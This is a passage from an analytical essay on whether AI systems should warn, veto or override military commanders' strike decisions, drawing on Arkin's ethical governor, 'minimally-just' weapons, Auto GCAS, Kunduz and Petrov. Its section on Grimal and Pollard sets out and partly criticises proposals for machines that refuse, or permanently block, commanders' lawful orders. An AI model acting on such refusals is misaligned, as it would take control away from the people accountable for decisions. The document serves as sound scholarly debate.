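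Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the comparison between humans and machines. Most militaries that adopt AI combine it with people, and each influences the other's mistakes. She notes that current targeting software can treat regular changes of phone number, along with other indicators, as evidence that someone is a combatant. Suppose a trader regularly changes numbers for business reasons, the software marks him as a fighter and a commander approves the strike. People chose the indicator, the software applied it and the commander accepted the result, so it would be arbitrary to classify his death as either a human error or a machine error.

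Bo also doubts that anyone has the numbers to compare machines with humans. States have not agreed what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. A test measures accuracy on one sample of data, and the result may not hold in a new place. Militaries keep much of the relevant information secret, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Without those statistics, the claim that the machine does better is unsupported.

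Her point about mixed causes is a weaker objection than it first seems, because a researcher can compare whole arrangements without assigning each mistake to a person or a machine. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) proposes a similar comparison, between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use conventional ones. For the white van, a researcher would count the wrongful strikes and missed threats of crews who receive a software warning and of crews who don't. The lack of statistics is a more serious problem. Nobody can say that warnings have lowered the rate of wrongful strikes without knowing the rate for crews who work without them.

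Bo adds that IHL requires judgements about context, which a machine can't make just by recognising objects. This is a strong objection to giving a machine the whole decision, but a weaker one to having it check a single fact, such as whether the van on the screen is the one the drone followed earlier.

### What "reliable" means

Even if somebody collected the numbers, a single score would not settle much. Wood argues that a weapon is reliable only for a certain task, in a certain place, in the hands of a certain user. A rifle that never jams in the laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. Familiarity matters too, because someone who knows a system well can predict what it will do and avoid using it where it will fail.

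Wood's clearest example is the anti-radiation missile, which locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of search and destroys it. Such missiles generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. The missile will do what its user wants over an area that holds only enemy radars, but over a city it may hit a civilian transmitter while working exactly as designed. A test report's figure of "99% reliable" does not measure this danger if it refers to how often the missile finds the strongest signal.

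Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the legal rule of distinction mainly governs how people use weapons, and only secondarily the weapons themselves. If so, anyone who claims that machines err less has to specify the target, the terrain and the crew. The claim that software identifies targets better than people is too vague to test, but a navy could check whether crews using a particular program mistake fewer fishing boats for attack craft on open water.

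Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is more pessimistic about such checks. It argues that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess AI systems, that opacity limits evaluation further, and that a military cannot lawfully field a system whose behaviour it doesn't sufficiently understand. Wood replies that soldiers and combat dogs are also opaque, yet can be highly reliable. This is partly right, since a handler can trust a dog to find explosives without knowing how it does so. But that trust comes from watching the dog find them many times in conditions like the ones ahead. A new targeting system has no such record when it first goes to war, so its opacity matters more.

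Writers disagree about how good a machine's record must be. Heller compares it with that of human soldiers. Arthur Holland Michel, whom Bo cites, thinks that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time is not good enough if the military cannot explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. Applied strictly, Michel's test would rule out most soldiers too, since few could explain their split-second errors. Heller's benchmark is more workable, but a machine could meet it by doing only slightly better than soldiers, who set a poor standard.

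The claim that machines err less is therefore plausible for narrow recognition tasks in familiar conditions, and unproven for strike decisions as a whole.

### Setting the balance for the white van

Santoro reaches his conclusion without field statistics. He argues that if the cues around the white van are regular enough to guide a person, a model can in principle use them too. Otherwise, he says, the person is relying on intuition, which is a poor basis for a life-and-death decision under stress and fatigue.

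The dilemma leaves out cues that are regular but never reach the machine. For example, a villager may tell the patrol that the van belongs to the local baker. This is excellent evidence, but no sensor has recorded it. Santoro partly allows for such cases, because he objects to operators who override a system with "no more information than the system itself possesses". His argument is strongest when the commander and the system have the same video, and it weakens whenever the commander knows something that nobody has entered into the system.

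To illustrate his reasoning, suppose that one white van in 50 carries a bomb, and that slowing down near a base is ten times as common among vans with bombs as among other vans. The odds that a van carries a bomb are 1 to 49 before anyone sees it slow down and 10 to 49 afterwards, a probability of about 17%. A second independent cue of the same strength raises the probability to 67%, and a third to 95%. A nervous soldier may feel sure after the first cue, while a model would weight each cue correctly if its designers knew the weights.

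Whether to fire depends on both the probability of a bomb and how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed threat. If leaders give weight W to a wrongful strike and M to a missed threat, firing has the lower expected harm only when the probability of a bomb is above W/(W + M). Leaders who think the two errors equally bad would fire above 50%, while those who think a wrongful strike four times as bad would fire only above 80%. At 67%, after two cues, the first group fires and the second holds, and no further data about vans can settle which is right.

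Santoro mainly argues that leaders must choose this balance in advance, because operators under time pressure will not choose it consistently and because it ought to reflect doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability. He is persuasive, since two crews who see the same van should not reach opposite decisions because one lost a friend that morning.

However, leaders could do all of this without giving a machine any power. The rules for some strikes in Syria already set a balance by requiring complete certainty about civilians, and people applied it. Santoro himself describes AI as a way of formalising what doctrine and rules of engagement already do. The balance also cannot be one fixed number, because proportionality depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve. The rule therefore has to specify how the threshold changes when the van stops beside a school. Santoro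 thinks predetermined rules matter most in new situations, but this claim is disputed, and it also bears on the machine's own errors.

The Kabul strike shows two ways the calculation could go wrong. The driver's acts looked more suspicious together, but his job at an aid organisation explained them all. A model that treated the acts as independent evidence would have multiplied their probabilities and reached false certainty. The records used for training can also be wrong. The strike team took the fireball as confirmation of a bomb, and if the inquiry had ended there, a model trained on the file would have learned that a white Corolla with jugs in the boot is a correct target.

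### The duty to use the better means

Some argue that if a machine commits fewer wrongful strikes in some class of decisions, a military ought to use it. Filler draws on dirty hands, the idea that leaders may be unable to avoid doing some wrong whatever they choose. In his view, commanders who pick a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained AI option do not remain innocent. They "accept foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety." The title of a 2023 work by Herwin Meerveld and colleagues, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*, makes a similar accusation, and Bo lists the work among those that argue from greater accuracy.

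Others find a legal duty in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires precautions in the choice of weapon and constant care to spare civilians. Heller concludes that a state able to reduce civilian casualties with an autonomous weapon would have to use it instead of soldiers. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and a prominent critic of these weapons, also accepted that such an obligation could arise. Margulies draws a more modest duty from constant care, which is to use new technology to give planners more information and help them deliberate better. This duty is easier to accept because an alert about a parked car can help even if the software is worse than a person at judging the whole attack.

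Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and questions the need for a human check. If a future weapon could learn from large amounts of data and adapt to its surroundings, a general rule that a person must approve each attack, or be able to override the weapon at any time, might lead to more civilian deaths. Hua would ask instead whether one can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. Where designers can program it to minimise civilian harm, Hua thinks they should aim for the best achievable compliance rather than a merely reasonable level. The argument depends on what such weapons turn out to be able to do, so it does not establish a present duty.

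A duty to prevent avoidable harm applies only to harm that the commander had reason to think avoidable. This is a difficulty for Filler, who describes the AI option as "less proven". A commander who declines a system with little record in this kind of terrain may be acting prudently, even if it later turns out that the system would have spared the people in the van. Filler seems aware of this, because he also says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. He rejects the further claim that machines are morally superior because they follow the laws of war more consistently than stressed soldiers. An algorithm trained in cities may be consistently wrong in the countryside, because it flags behaviour that means nothing there.

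The machine's drawbacks must also be acceptable. It may miss threats or cause delays, and a force that can strike faster and with more confidence may strike more often. Suppose that five in every hundred strikes are wrongful, and that software halves this rate while the number of strikes rises from 100 to 300. The force then commits seven or eight wrongful strikes instead of five. A machine that only blocks strikes is less likely to cause this problem than one that finds targets, but it could still make commanders more willing to order attacks because they expect it to stop the wrongful ones.

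Heller sees a related danger that democratic governments may find it easier to start wars if autonomous weapons reduce casualties. He calls this the most persuasive objection to the weapons, but adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that a military could comply perfectly with the laws of war and still commit morally wrongful killing on a massive scale. A low rate of legal violations therefore cannot by itself show that using a weapon is right.

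Some people would reject the duty however well the machine performed, because they think a machine should not make such decisions. Trabucco and Heller answer that this means choosing more death over less just so that humans do the killing. Their answer is a strong objection to banning weapons that would spare civilians, but it leaves open how to spare them, which is the largest gap in the argument.

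### The best available corrective

The premises support whatever reduces wrongful deaths most with acceptable drawbacks. To conclude that machines should correct commanders, one must also show that machine correction does this better than the alternatives, many of which are people and procedures. On the *Vincennes*, a large screen showing whether an aircraft was climbing might have been enough to prevent the mistake, and so might a radio call from the *Sides*. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recommended giving someone the job of arguing against a strike.

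Heller doubts that training can do much about bias, but his own proposal also relies on human judgement, exercised before battle. He wants people to certify a weapon by selecting a lawful target or class of targets, then making sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. He trusts this decision more than one made in battle because the people making it have time and information and are not under fire. People who write a checklist, redesign a screen or decide that no crew may fire into a yard until someone has found out who lives there can have the same advantages. If people decide better in calm conditions, that is a reason to make more decisions in those conditions, with or without AI.

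The United States tried to build such a corrective in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, when the Department of Defense adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan relied mainly on staff, training and procedure. It called for specialists to advise commands on the civilians living around a target, safeguards against misidentification and confirmation bias, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and spread lessons. In 2025 the American press reported that new leaders at the Pentagon intended to close the offices that ran the plan.

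Such a programme affects how commanders compare with machines. If a government removes the specialists who would have asked who lived in the yard, its commanders will make more preventable mistakes, and software that catches some of them will look impressive. The software might add very little where the programme was working. But specialists need time, so such a programme will help more with a target that a force watches for eight hours than with an aircraft that arrives in seven minutes. The case for software may be strongest when commanders have to decide quickly.

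Even where the machine errs less often than the commander, its lower error rate doesn't show that it should prevail when they disagree. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, the commander would get 100 wrong and the machine 50, including 20 that both would get wrong. For simplicity, this counts wrongful strikes and missed threats together. The two would disagree 110 times, and the machine would be right in 80 of those cases and the commander in 30. If the machine always prevailed, the errors would fall from 100 to 50.

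Now suppose that the machine can only warn. If the commander accepts 70 of the 80 correct warnings and only five of the 30 mistaken ones, 35 errors remain, fewer than either would make alone. This could happen if the commander often knows why a warning is mistaken, as with the baker's van. But if the commander accepts half of each kind, 75 errors remain, and letting the machine prevail would have been better. The case for letting machines overrule commanders rather than advise them therefore depends on how well commanders tell good warnings from bad ones, which a machine's accuracy score does not measure.

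## Machines that can stop a strike but cannot order one

A veto gives a machine less power than any other way of overruling a commander. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several machines with a veto, and F-16 pilots already fly with a system that takes the controls from them in one narrow situation.

### Why stopping differs from striking

A mistaken order to strike the white van can kill a family, while a mistaken stop lets the van drive on. Most people think killing an innocent person is harder to justify than failing to prevent a death, so they would consider the mistaken order worse. A mistaken stop is also easier to undo, because a commander can often order the strike again after a check.

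A veto also limits the harm a malfunction can do, because a machine that can only block attacks cannot by itself cause a wrongful strike. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the legal scholars Grimal and Pollard argue that failures in a machine that checks nuclear launch orders matter less than those of an autonomous weapon, because the machine cannot authorise force.

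The difference is less clear if the van really is carrying a bomb toward a gate where twenty soldiers are standing. The commander orders a strike, but the software misclassifies a pharmacy's advertisement on the van as a medical emblem and blocks the launch. The machine has stopped the commander from defending the soldiers, which is more than failing to save them. Similarly, someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done more than fail to rescue the swimmer.

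The lifeguard comparison applies only when the strike would have rescued someone. An attack on an ammunition store can usually wait until tomorrow, so a mistaken veto does little harm. When a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, there is no time to reverse a mistaken veto, and it could kill the whole crew. The moral advantage of stopping a strike over ordering one therefore shrinks as the danger becomes more immediate.

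A mistaken veto often puts civilians at risk as well as soldiers, because many strikes are meant to protect both. The risk therefore cannot be justified just by pointing out that soldiers have accepted danger and the family in the van has not. The team in Kabul believed it was protecting the crowds at the airport. If the car had carried a bomb, a veto might have led to the deaths of people as innocent as the Ahmadi children. The case for a veto is strongest where a delay exposes nobody to an attack. Whether a veto saves lives overall depends on how often the human and the machine each make mistakes.

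### The ethical governor

The best-known design comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who published a prototype with colleagues in 2009. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through five steps:

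1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It retrieves the rules that apply. The laws of war are in a permanent store that nobody can change without special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the mission are in a temporary one.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
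4. If no prohibition applies, it looks for a rule that requires an attack. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.
5. It estimates the harm from each available weapon and release position, and looks for a combination that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the designers had scored the convoy as important enough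 to permit a small amount of civilian harm.

In the taxi case, the governor, which can block an attack, also determines that the rules require one, then chooses the bomb and where to release it. Someone who accepts a machine veto because people still decide whom to kill could reasonably object. The governor also restrains a robot rather than a commander, although engineers could keep only its prohibitions and apply them to human orders.

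The simulation supplied the facts that are hardest to establish in war, including that the people in view were soldiers and that they were in a cemetery. Arkin's team openly assumed that future sensors would identify targets accurately, and the harm scores were hypothetical. The prototype therefore showed that a program can apply coded rules to correct information, but not that it would have such information in war. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little feedback from the Pentagon and did not know whether it would use the design.

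### The minimally-just weapon

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler "minimally-just" weapon, which only has to recognise a few things that it must not hit. They call Arkin's governor "maximally just" because it has to work out everything that an armed robot may do.

People choose the target through the normal military process and give its details to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, software checks the target area for protected symbols such as the red cross, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons) and protected sites. Engineers could program in the locations of hospitals, schools and religious buildings beforehand. If the software unexpectedly detects any of these, the weapon abandons the order and follows a failsafe instruction. It also records what happened so that people can review it.

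The word "unexpectedly" greatly limits the veto. A hospital can lose its legal protection if fighters use it to attack, though normally only after a warning. If planners know about the red cross on the roof and have decided that the building is a lawful target, the weapon still strikes. The veto can therefore stop an attack by a commander who did not know about a clinic, but not an unlawful attack by one who did.

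The design does have an advantage over any check made at headquarters, because software in the weapon can look at the target again seconds before impact. Galliott and Scholz give the example of a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. Planners may have checked the bridge, but the train arrived after they had finished. A train carries no protected emblem, so designers would have to add trains to the list. However, a bomb that abandons its target still has to land somewhere, and over a dense city there may be nowhere harmless.

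Galliott and Scholz believe that militaries have a moral duty to develop such weapons because the technology already exists. They consider the maximal version optional and possibly wrong, since its complicated reasoning could introduce fatal errors. Their case for simplicity is persuasive, because a short list of prohibitions is easier to test than a program that weighs lives. But they propose a concept without reporting a trial of it, and some items on their list are harder to recognise than others. A large red cross on a white roof is much easier to identify than a frightened man trying to surrender. They also pay little attention to the soldiers who may be waiting for the weapon to arrive. If it often aborted by mistake, the duty to use it would be much weaker.

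### The system that takes the controls

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the clearest record of a machine overriding people in military service. It prevents accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The system does not choose targets or stop attacks.

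The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. It acts as soon as the predicted path touches the ground, according to Edwards AFB News. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear.

In December 2026 Tal Galor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system and was announcing a sale, so it had an interest in a high number. But the figure is close to an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which dates the first rescue credits from September 2014. The laboratory, which also helped to develop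 the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, though investigators can't examine that estimate as they can the actual rescues.

One of the people it saved was a trainee from an allied country. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that he lost consciousness under high gravitational force and that the system recovered his F-16. The trainee was unconscious, so the system did not override any decision of his, but it does override a disoriented pilot who is flying towards a hillside and believes the aircraft is level.

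Pilots have several reasons to accept this. The system protects their lives by preventing a crash that no pilot wants. It takes control only when a crash is imminent, then gives it back, and Defence Blog adds that the pilot can override it. Testing also gave pilots reason to trust it. According to Air Combat Command, the test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Edwards AFB News quotes a pilot named O'Sullivan, who had seen the system work: "it does what it's supposed to". His squadron's checklist includes making sure it is on. These views come from people who saw it succeed, so they may not represent all pilots.

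A veto over strikes would lack some of these advantages. A commander who orders an attack wants it to happen, and a mistaken veto may endanger the commander's own troops. The machine would also have to judge people and vehicles, which are harder to assess than the height of a mountain. A veto on strikes against hospitals closely resembles Auto GCAS, because hospitals, like mountains, do not move, and software can compare their recorded positions with the point at which a weapon is aimed. Pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS is therefore better evidence for a veto based on a map of protected places than for one based on a machine's judgement of people's intentions.

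### Whether a robot should refuse an unlawful order

Grimal and Pollard want a machine to judge the order itself. Human soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to torture a prisoner, but they may obey anyway because they fear a court martial or being thought cowards by their comrades. A machine has no career or reputation to protect. Grimal and Pollard conclude that once a machine can check orders reliably, the duty of precautions may require commanders to use it and respect its refusals.

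Countries disagree about which orders soldiers should refuse, so engineers who wanted to program a machine with "the soldier's duty to disobey" would first have to choose which country's doctrine to follow. Under American doctrine, soldiers should distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal. The courts did not accept his argument, and he left the army with an unfavourable discharge. German doctrine also lets soldiers refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no military purpose. In 2005 a German court, citing freedom of conscience, acquitted a major who had refused to work on a project that might have supported the same war.

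Grimal and Pollard take a middle course and propose a four-stage test. The machine first checks that the order is authentic. It then checks whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. Next, it compares the order with treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person who gave it was acting out of revenge or fear. Finally, it lets the order proceed or refuses it.

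They distinguish three kinds of refusal. In a passive refusal, the machine tells the commander what it found but allows a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order but still allows similar ones later. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar orders in future. A passive refusal is little more than a challenge, since the commander can repeat the order. A preventative refusal could leave a unit unable to defend itself, because the machine's mistake about one van would carry over to the next.

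The weakest part of the proposal is that it lets the machine refuse lawful orders. Grimal and Pollard say that the machine should reject even an order that complies with IHL if it finds evidence of human error, such as a desire for revenge. But an angry commander can be right about a target. If the van carries a bomb, the people at the gate need the strike whatever the commander's motives. If the commander seems angry, the machine should recheck the evidence, but it should not block the attack for that reason alone if the evidence holds up.

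Grimal and Pollard are also inconsistent about how much power the machine should have. In their most extreme example, a submarine has lost contact with headquarters and the machine examines an order to launch a nuclear weapon. Here they prefer passive refusal, which they describe as a word of caution to the commander. Yet in their conclusion they write that the machine "could, would, and should abort a nuclear launch" if its checks raised a warning. Passive refusal is easier to defend at present, because the future machines they imagine, which they even call "conscious", have abilities far beyond simple recognition.

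One of their two supporting examples from aviation is the anti-stall system, which lowers an aircraft's nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They describe such overriding as purely beneficial, but they mention in a footnote the malfunctioning system that led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. That system pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and two crashes killed 346 people. Overriding a pilot to prevent an accident is safe only if the machine correctly detects that one is coming.

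Their other example is Iran Air 655, where they suggest their test might have detected the airliner's identification signal and stopped the *Vincennes* from firing. This is possible, but a check that relied on the stray military code would have supported the crew's mistake, while one that compared the reported descent with the ship's own radar would have exposed it. Access to the right measurement therefore mattered more than the power to refuse.

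### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The attack killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew meant to hit a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had captured.

The aircraft had taken off early to help troops in combat, without a normal briefing and without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Equipment failures then prevented it from sending video or electronic messages. The crew thought a missile had been fired at them and moved to a wider orbit, where their targeting system was less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intended building, the system pointed to an open field. They looked nearby for a large building matching the description they had received, and found the hospital. When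 they returned to their original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but they continued to rely on the description.

A weapon that looked only for protected symbols would probably have failed to stop the strike on the hospital. MSF had put its flags on the roof, but its logo is not a red cross, and the crew saw no sign at night that the building was a hospital. The gunship was also firing ordinary shells, which have no camera or steering, so Galliott and Scholz's check would have had to run in the aircraft's fire-control computer.

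A check against a list of protected places would have had a much better chance. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and software could have compared them with the point where the guns were aimed. It would have needed an up-to-date list, so the system should have refused to arm the guns, or at least warned the crew, if nobody had loaded one. It would also have needed the actual aiming point, because the coordinates the crew had typed in belonged to the intended building, and a check of those would have approved the attack.

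Headquarters at Bagram had another chance to stop the strike. About a minute before firing, the crew reported the hospital's true coordinates as their target. Headquarters staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it. A computer could have found the match almost immediately. It would still have needed a way to stop the aircraft, perhaps through an officer with a radio, because the electronic link had failed.

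Arkin's governor would have blocked the attack if it had been given the same list. Without the list, the result would have depended on how it identified the target. The crew saw no hostile activity at the building, and the output of their own targeting system eventually conflicted with their identification. A governor that used these facts might have rated the identification too uncertain, but one that simply accepted it would have had no prohibition to apply. Grimal and Pollard's test would have faced the same difficulty, because even a careful assessment is wrong if the building has been misidentified.

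The crew could probably have switched off such a veto. A military would be reluctant to install a block that nobody could lift, because gunships often fire close to buildings to protect troops and no-strike lists include some places for policy reasons. But the investigation found that the crew did not know they were attacking a hospital. An alert identifying it as one would have given them a strong reason to stop, and might have been enough.

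An alert might still not have been enough, because the crew had already disregarded a targeting system that pointed to a different building and could have dismissed the message as another fault. A hold that only headquarters could lift would have made someone outside the aircraft look at the match. The delay would have done little harm, since the crew had seen nobody firing from the building.

A rule requiring an immediate pause when someone reports that a hospital is under fire could also have saved lives, without any AI. The attack began at 2:08 a.m. At about 2:20, MSF called an American officer to say that its hospital was under fire, but the military did not realise its mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

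### How a veto could fail

The most obvious way to defeat a veto is to fake a protected sign. A fighter could paint a red cross on the van's roof, and a minimally-just weapon would abort. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection to deceive an enemy. They add that militaries could ask the Red Cross whether a marked site is genuine. Once planners had exposed the fake, the sign would no longer be unexpected, so it would no longer make the weapon abort.

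Their answer works for a building, which will still be there after a telephone call, but a van may be gone within minutes. Human pilots also face this trick, and should hold fire if they cannot tell whether an ambulance is real. The machine adds a new danger only if it is easier to fool than a pilot, or if fighters learn exactly which pattern makes it abort.

Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs. A classifier, a program that assigns an image to a category, classified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed-limit sign. Fighters could use similar methods to create a red cross that software detects and people cannot see. Someone could also alter the emblem on a real hospital so that people still recognise it but the software does not.

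Other researchers found that detectors, which first have to locate an object in a scene, still recognised the altered stop signs. Galliott and Scholz find this somewhat reassuring but call for further research. However, researchers have since fooled detectors with printed patterns as well. Galliott and Scholz also want developers to share code and images worldwide so that others can find weaknesses, but enemies could study the same material. A list of coordinates is harder to fool with paint, though it will miss a field hospital that opened yesterday. Using both methods would cover some of the gaps in each.

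Deceiving the machine with a false emblem protects a fighter and causes a missed threat. Hiding a hospital's emblem leaves the hospital as exposed as it would be without a veto, or more exposed if the crew has become less careful because it expects the machine to catch mistakes.

Another objection is that nobody can code proportionality, because no formula can determine how many civilian lives a military gain is worth. This is a serious problem for Arkin's governor, which relies on a table that permits no civilian harm at the lowest level of military importance and a great deal at the highest. Someone has to decide which level the convoy belongs to, and that decision may determine whether the people in the taxi live or die. Grimal and Pollard's test has the same problem, since they accept that programmers would have to assign numerical values to people and objects.

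Galliott and Scholz avoid the difficulty by leaving proportionality to people. Their weapon only has to identify a hospital, not assess how much it is worth. So it would not prevent an attack on a lawful target in a crowded market. A machine could still warn that the market was full, but a commander would have to decide what to do.

Finally, commanders could switch the veto off. Arkin's design allows operators to override some rules, and Grimal and Pollard note that some states may prefer machines that make sure people follow orders. The usual safeguard is to keep a record. The minimally-just weapon would log its decisions, and Arkin told Hyman that his system would send a message to military lawyers. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks, but it will deter only those who expect the lawyers to act.

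Even so, a veto that people can switch off may prevent many serious mistakes. The crews in Kunduz and Kabul did not set out to kill patients or children, so they would have had no reason to disable a system that protected them. When commanders want to attack civilians, the veto's strength depends on who is allowed to remove it.

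## Why the same argument counts against the machine

People decide who may remove a machine's veto, and they also make almost every other choice the machine depends on. They choose the data it learns from, write its rules and set the level of certainty at which it raises an alarm. They do this away from the fighting, usually rested and with time to think, but they can still be wrong. If commanders need a check because they make mistakes, the machine and the people who build it need one too.

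Military Times reported two examples from the September 2026 hearing in Washington. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that when commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that decision. A machine veto built on either the assumption or the decision would allow the resulting strikes, even if it recognised the people in view accurately.

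### Whether the checking ever ends

If the machine needs a check, whatever checks it seems to need one too. Human engineers would also write any program that checks it, and a human reviewer has the same weaknesses as the commander. The argument from error then appears to require an endless series of checks.

The aim of checking is to reduce wrongful deaths, and an imperfect check can do that even if no other check has certified it. Needing a check on every check would be fatal only if the aim were certainty. Suppose a force proposes 1,000 strikes, 100 of them against the wrong targets. Each check stops half of the wrongful strikes that reach it and also blocks 5% of the lawful ones, and the checks fail independently. The first check prevents 50 wrongful strikes but blocks 45 lawful ones, so 45 threats are missed. The second prevents another 25 wrongful strikes, the third about 12 and the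 fourth about six, while each blocks roughly 40 lawful strikes. Leaders who think a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a missed threat would stop after the third check, because a fourth would do more harm than good.

The calculation holds only if the human and the machine make their errors independently, which is hard to achieve. If both rely on the same faulty database or assumption, they will make the same mistake, called a shared-cause error. A useful check needs a different source of information. The radar's altitude reading would have been such a source for the crew that shot down Iran Air 655.

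No number of checks can settle whether five to one is the right ratio. If leaders fix the ratio in advance, as Santoro wants, and choose badly, their mistake applies to every strike. Courts, legislatures and voters can challenge the ratio only if they know what it is.

### Petrov and the Patriot crews

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He explained in interviews years later that he did not expect anyone to start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' alarm.

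Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. He also said he had been far from certain that the warning was false. His best reason for doubting it came from his general knowledge of strategy, which no satellite could supply, but engineers could have written the same reason into the software as a rule that a handful of launches without radar confirmation does not count as an attack. The episode supports an independent check on a machine's warning, but that check does not have to be a sceptical officer who happens to be on shift.

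Twenty years later, American crews trusted their machines. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile diving towards it. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little chance to consult anyone else. They had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

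Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

People were supervising the weapon that killed the Tornado crew. They could refuse to fire, but they had little information that could have justified refusing. Petrov had a reason to doubt his machine and training that helped him see it. The board concluded that if the battery had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short automatic hold might therefore have saved the two men, but against a real missile it could have killed the battery's crew. Designers would have had to weigh those risks in light of the actual threat from Iraq, whose air force was not flying.

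### Situations that nobody has seen before

Critics of military AI often object that combat is too varied for any set of training data to cover. Santoro replies that the objection also applies to people. If a model trained on extensive operational data cannot handle a situation, he sees no reason to expect better from one overloaded person with seconds to decide. He thinks rules set in advance matter most in new situations, because intuition is most likely to fail there.

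Ramos thinks that ground combat requires judging people's intentions, which software will not learn to do from more data. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure in an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers infer intentions from behaviour and setting, while software compares an image with patterns it has learned. Ramos is arguing against people such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who according to Ramos treat this limitation as temporary.

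The Washington hearing opened with an incident that seems to support Ramos. According to Military Times, the American squad leader Nick Ellison was in Kirkuk in 2004 when he came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic in his face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A program that treated anyone firing a machine gun near a patrol as hostile would have recommended killing them.

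However, a better rule could also have spared the men, such as one requiring evidence that they were aiming at somebody. The experiments Heller collected found that people often misread fear in faces. And this story reached Congress because Ellison was right. Cases in which a soldier saw panic, held fire and died would be evidence for the other side, but nobody has counted either kind of case.

Santoro's reply is incomplete because a situation can be new to a model without being new to a person. A model is limited to its training data, while a soldier has also attended weddings, seen frightened people and watched children play. The data from earlier battles may contain no celebratory gunfire, but a sergeant who has spent six months in Iraq has probably heard some. Conversely, software may have processed thousands of examples of a radar signal that a new operator has never seen.

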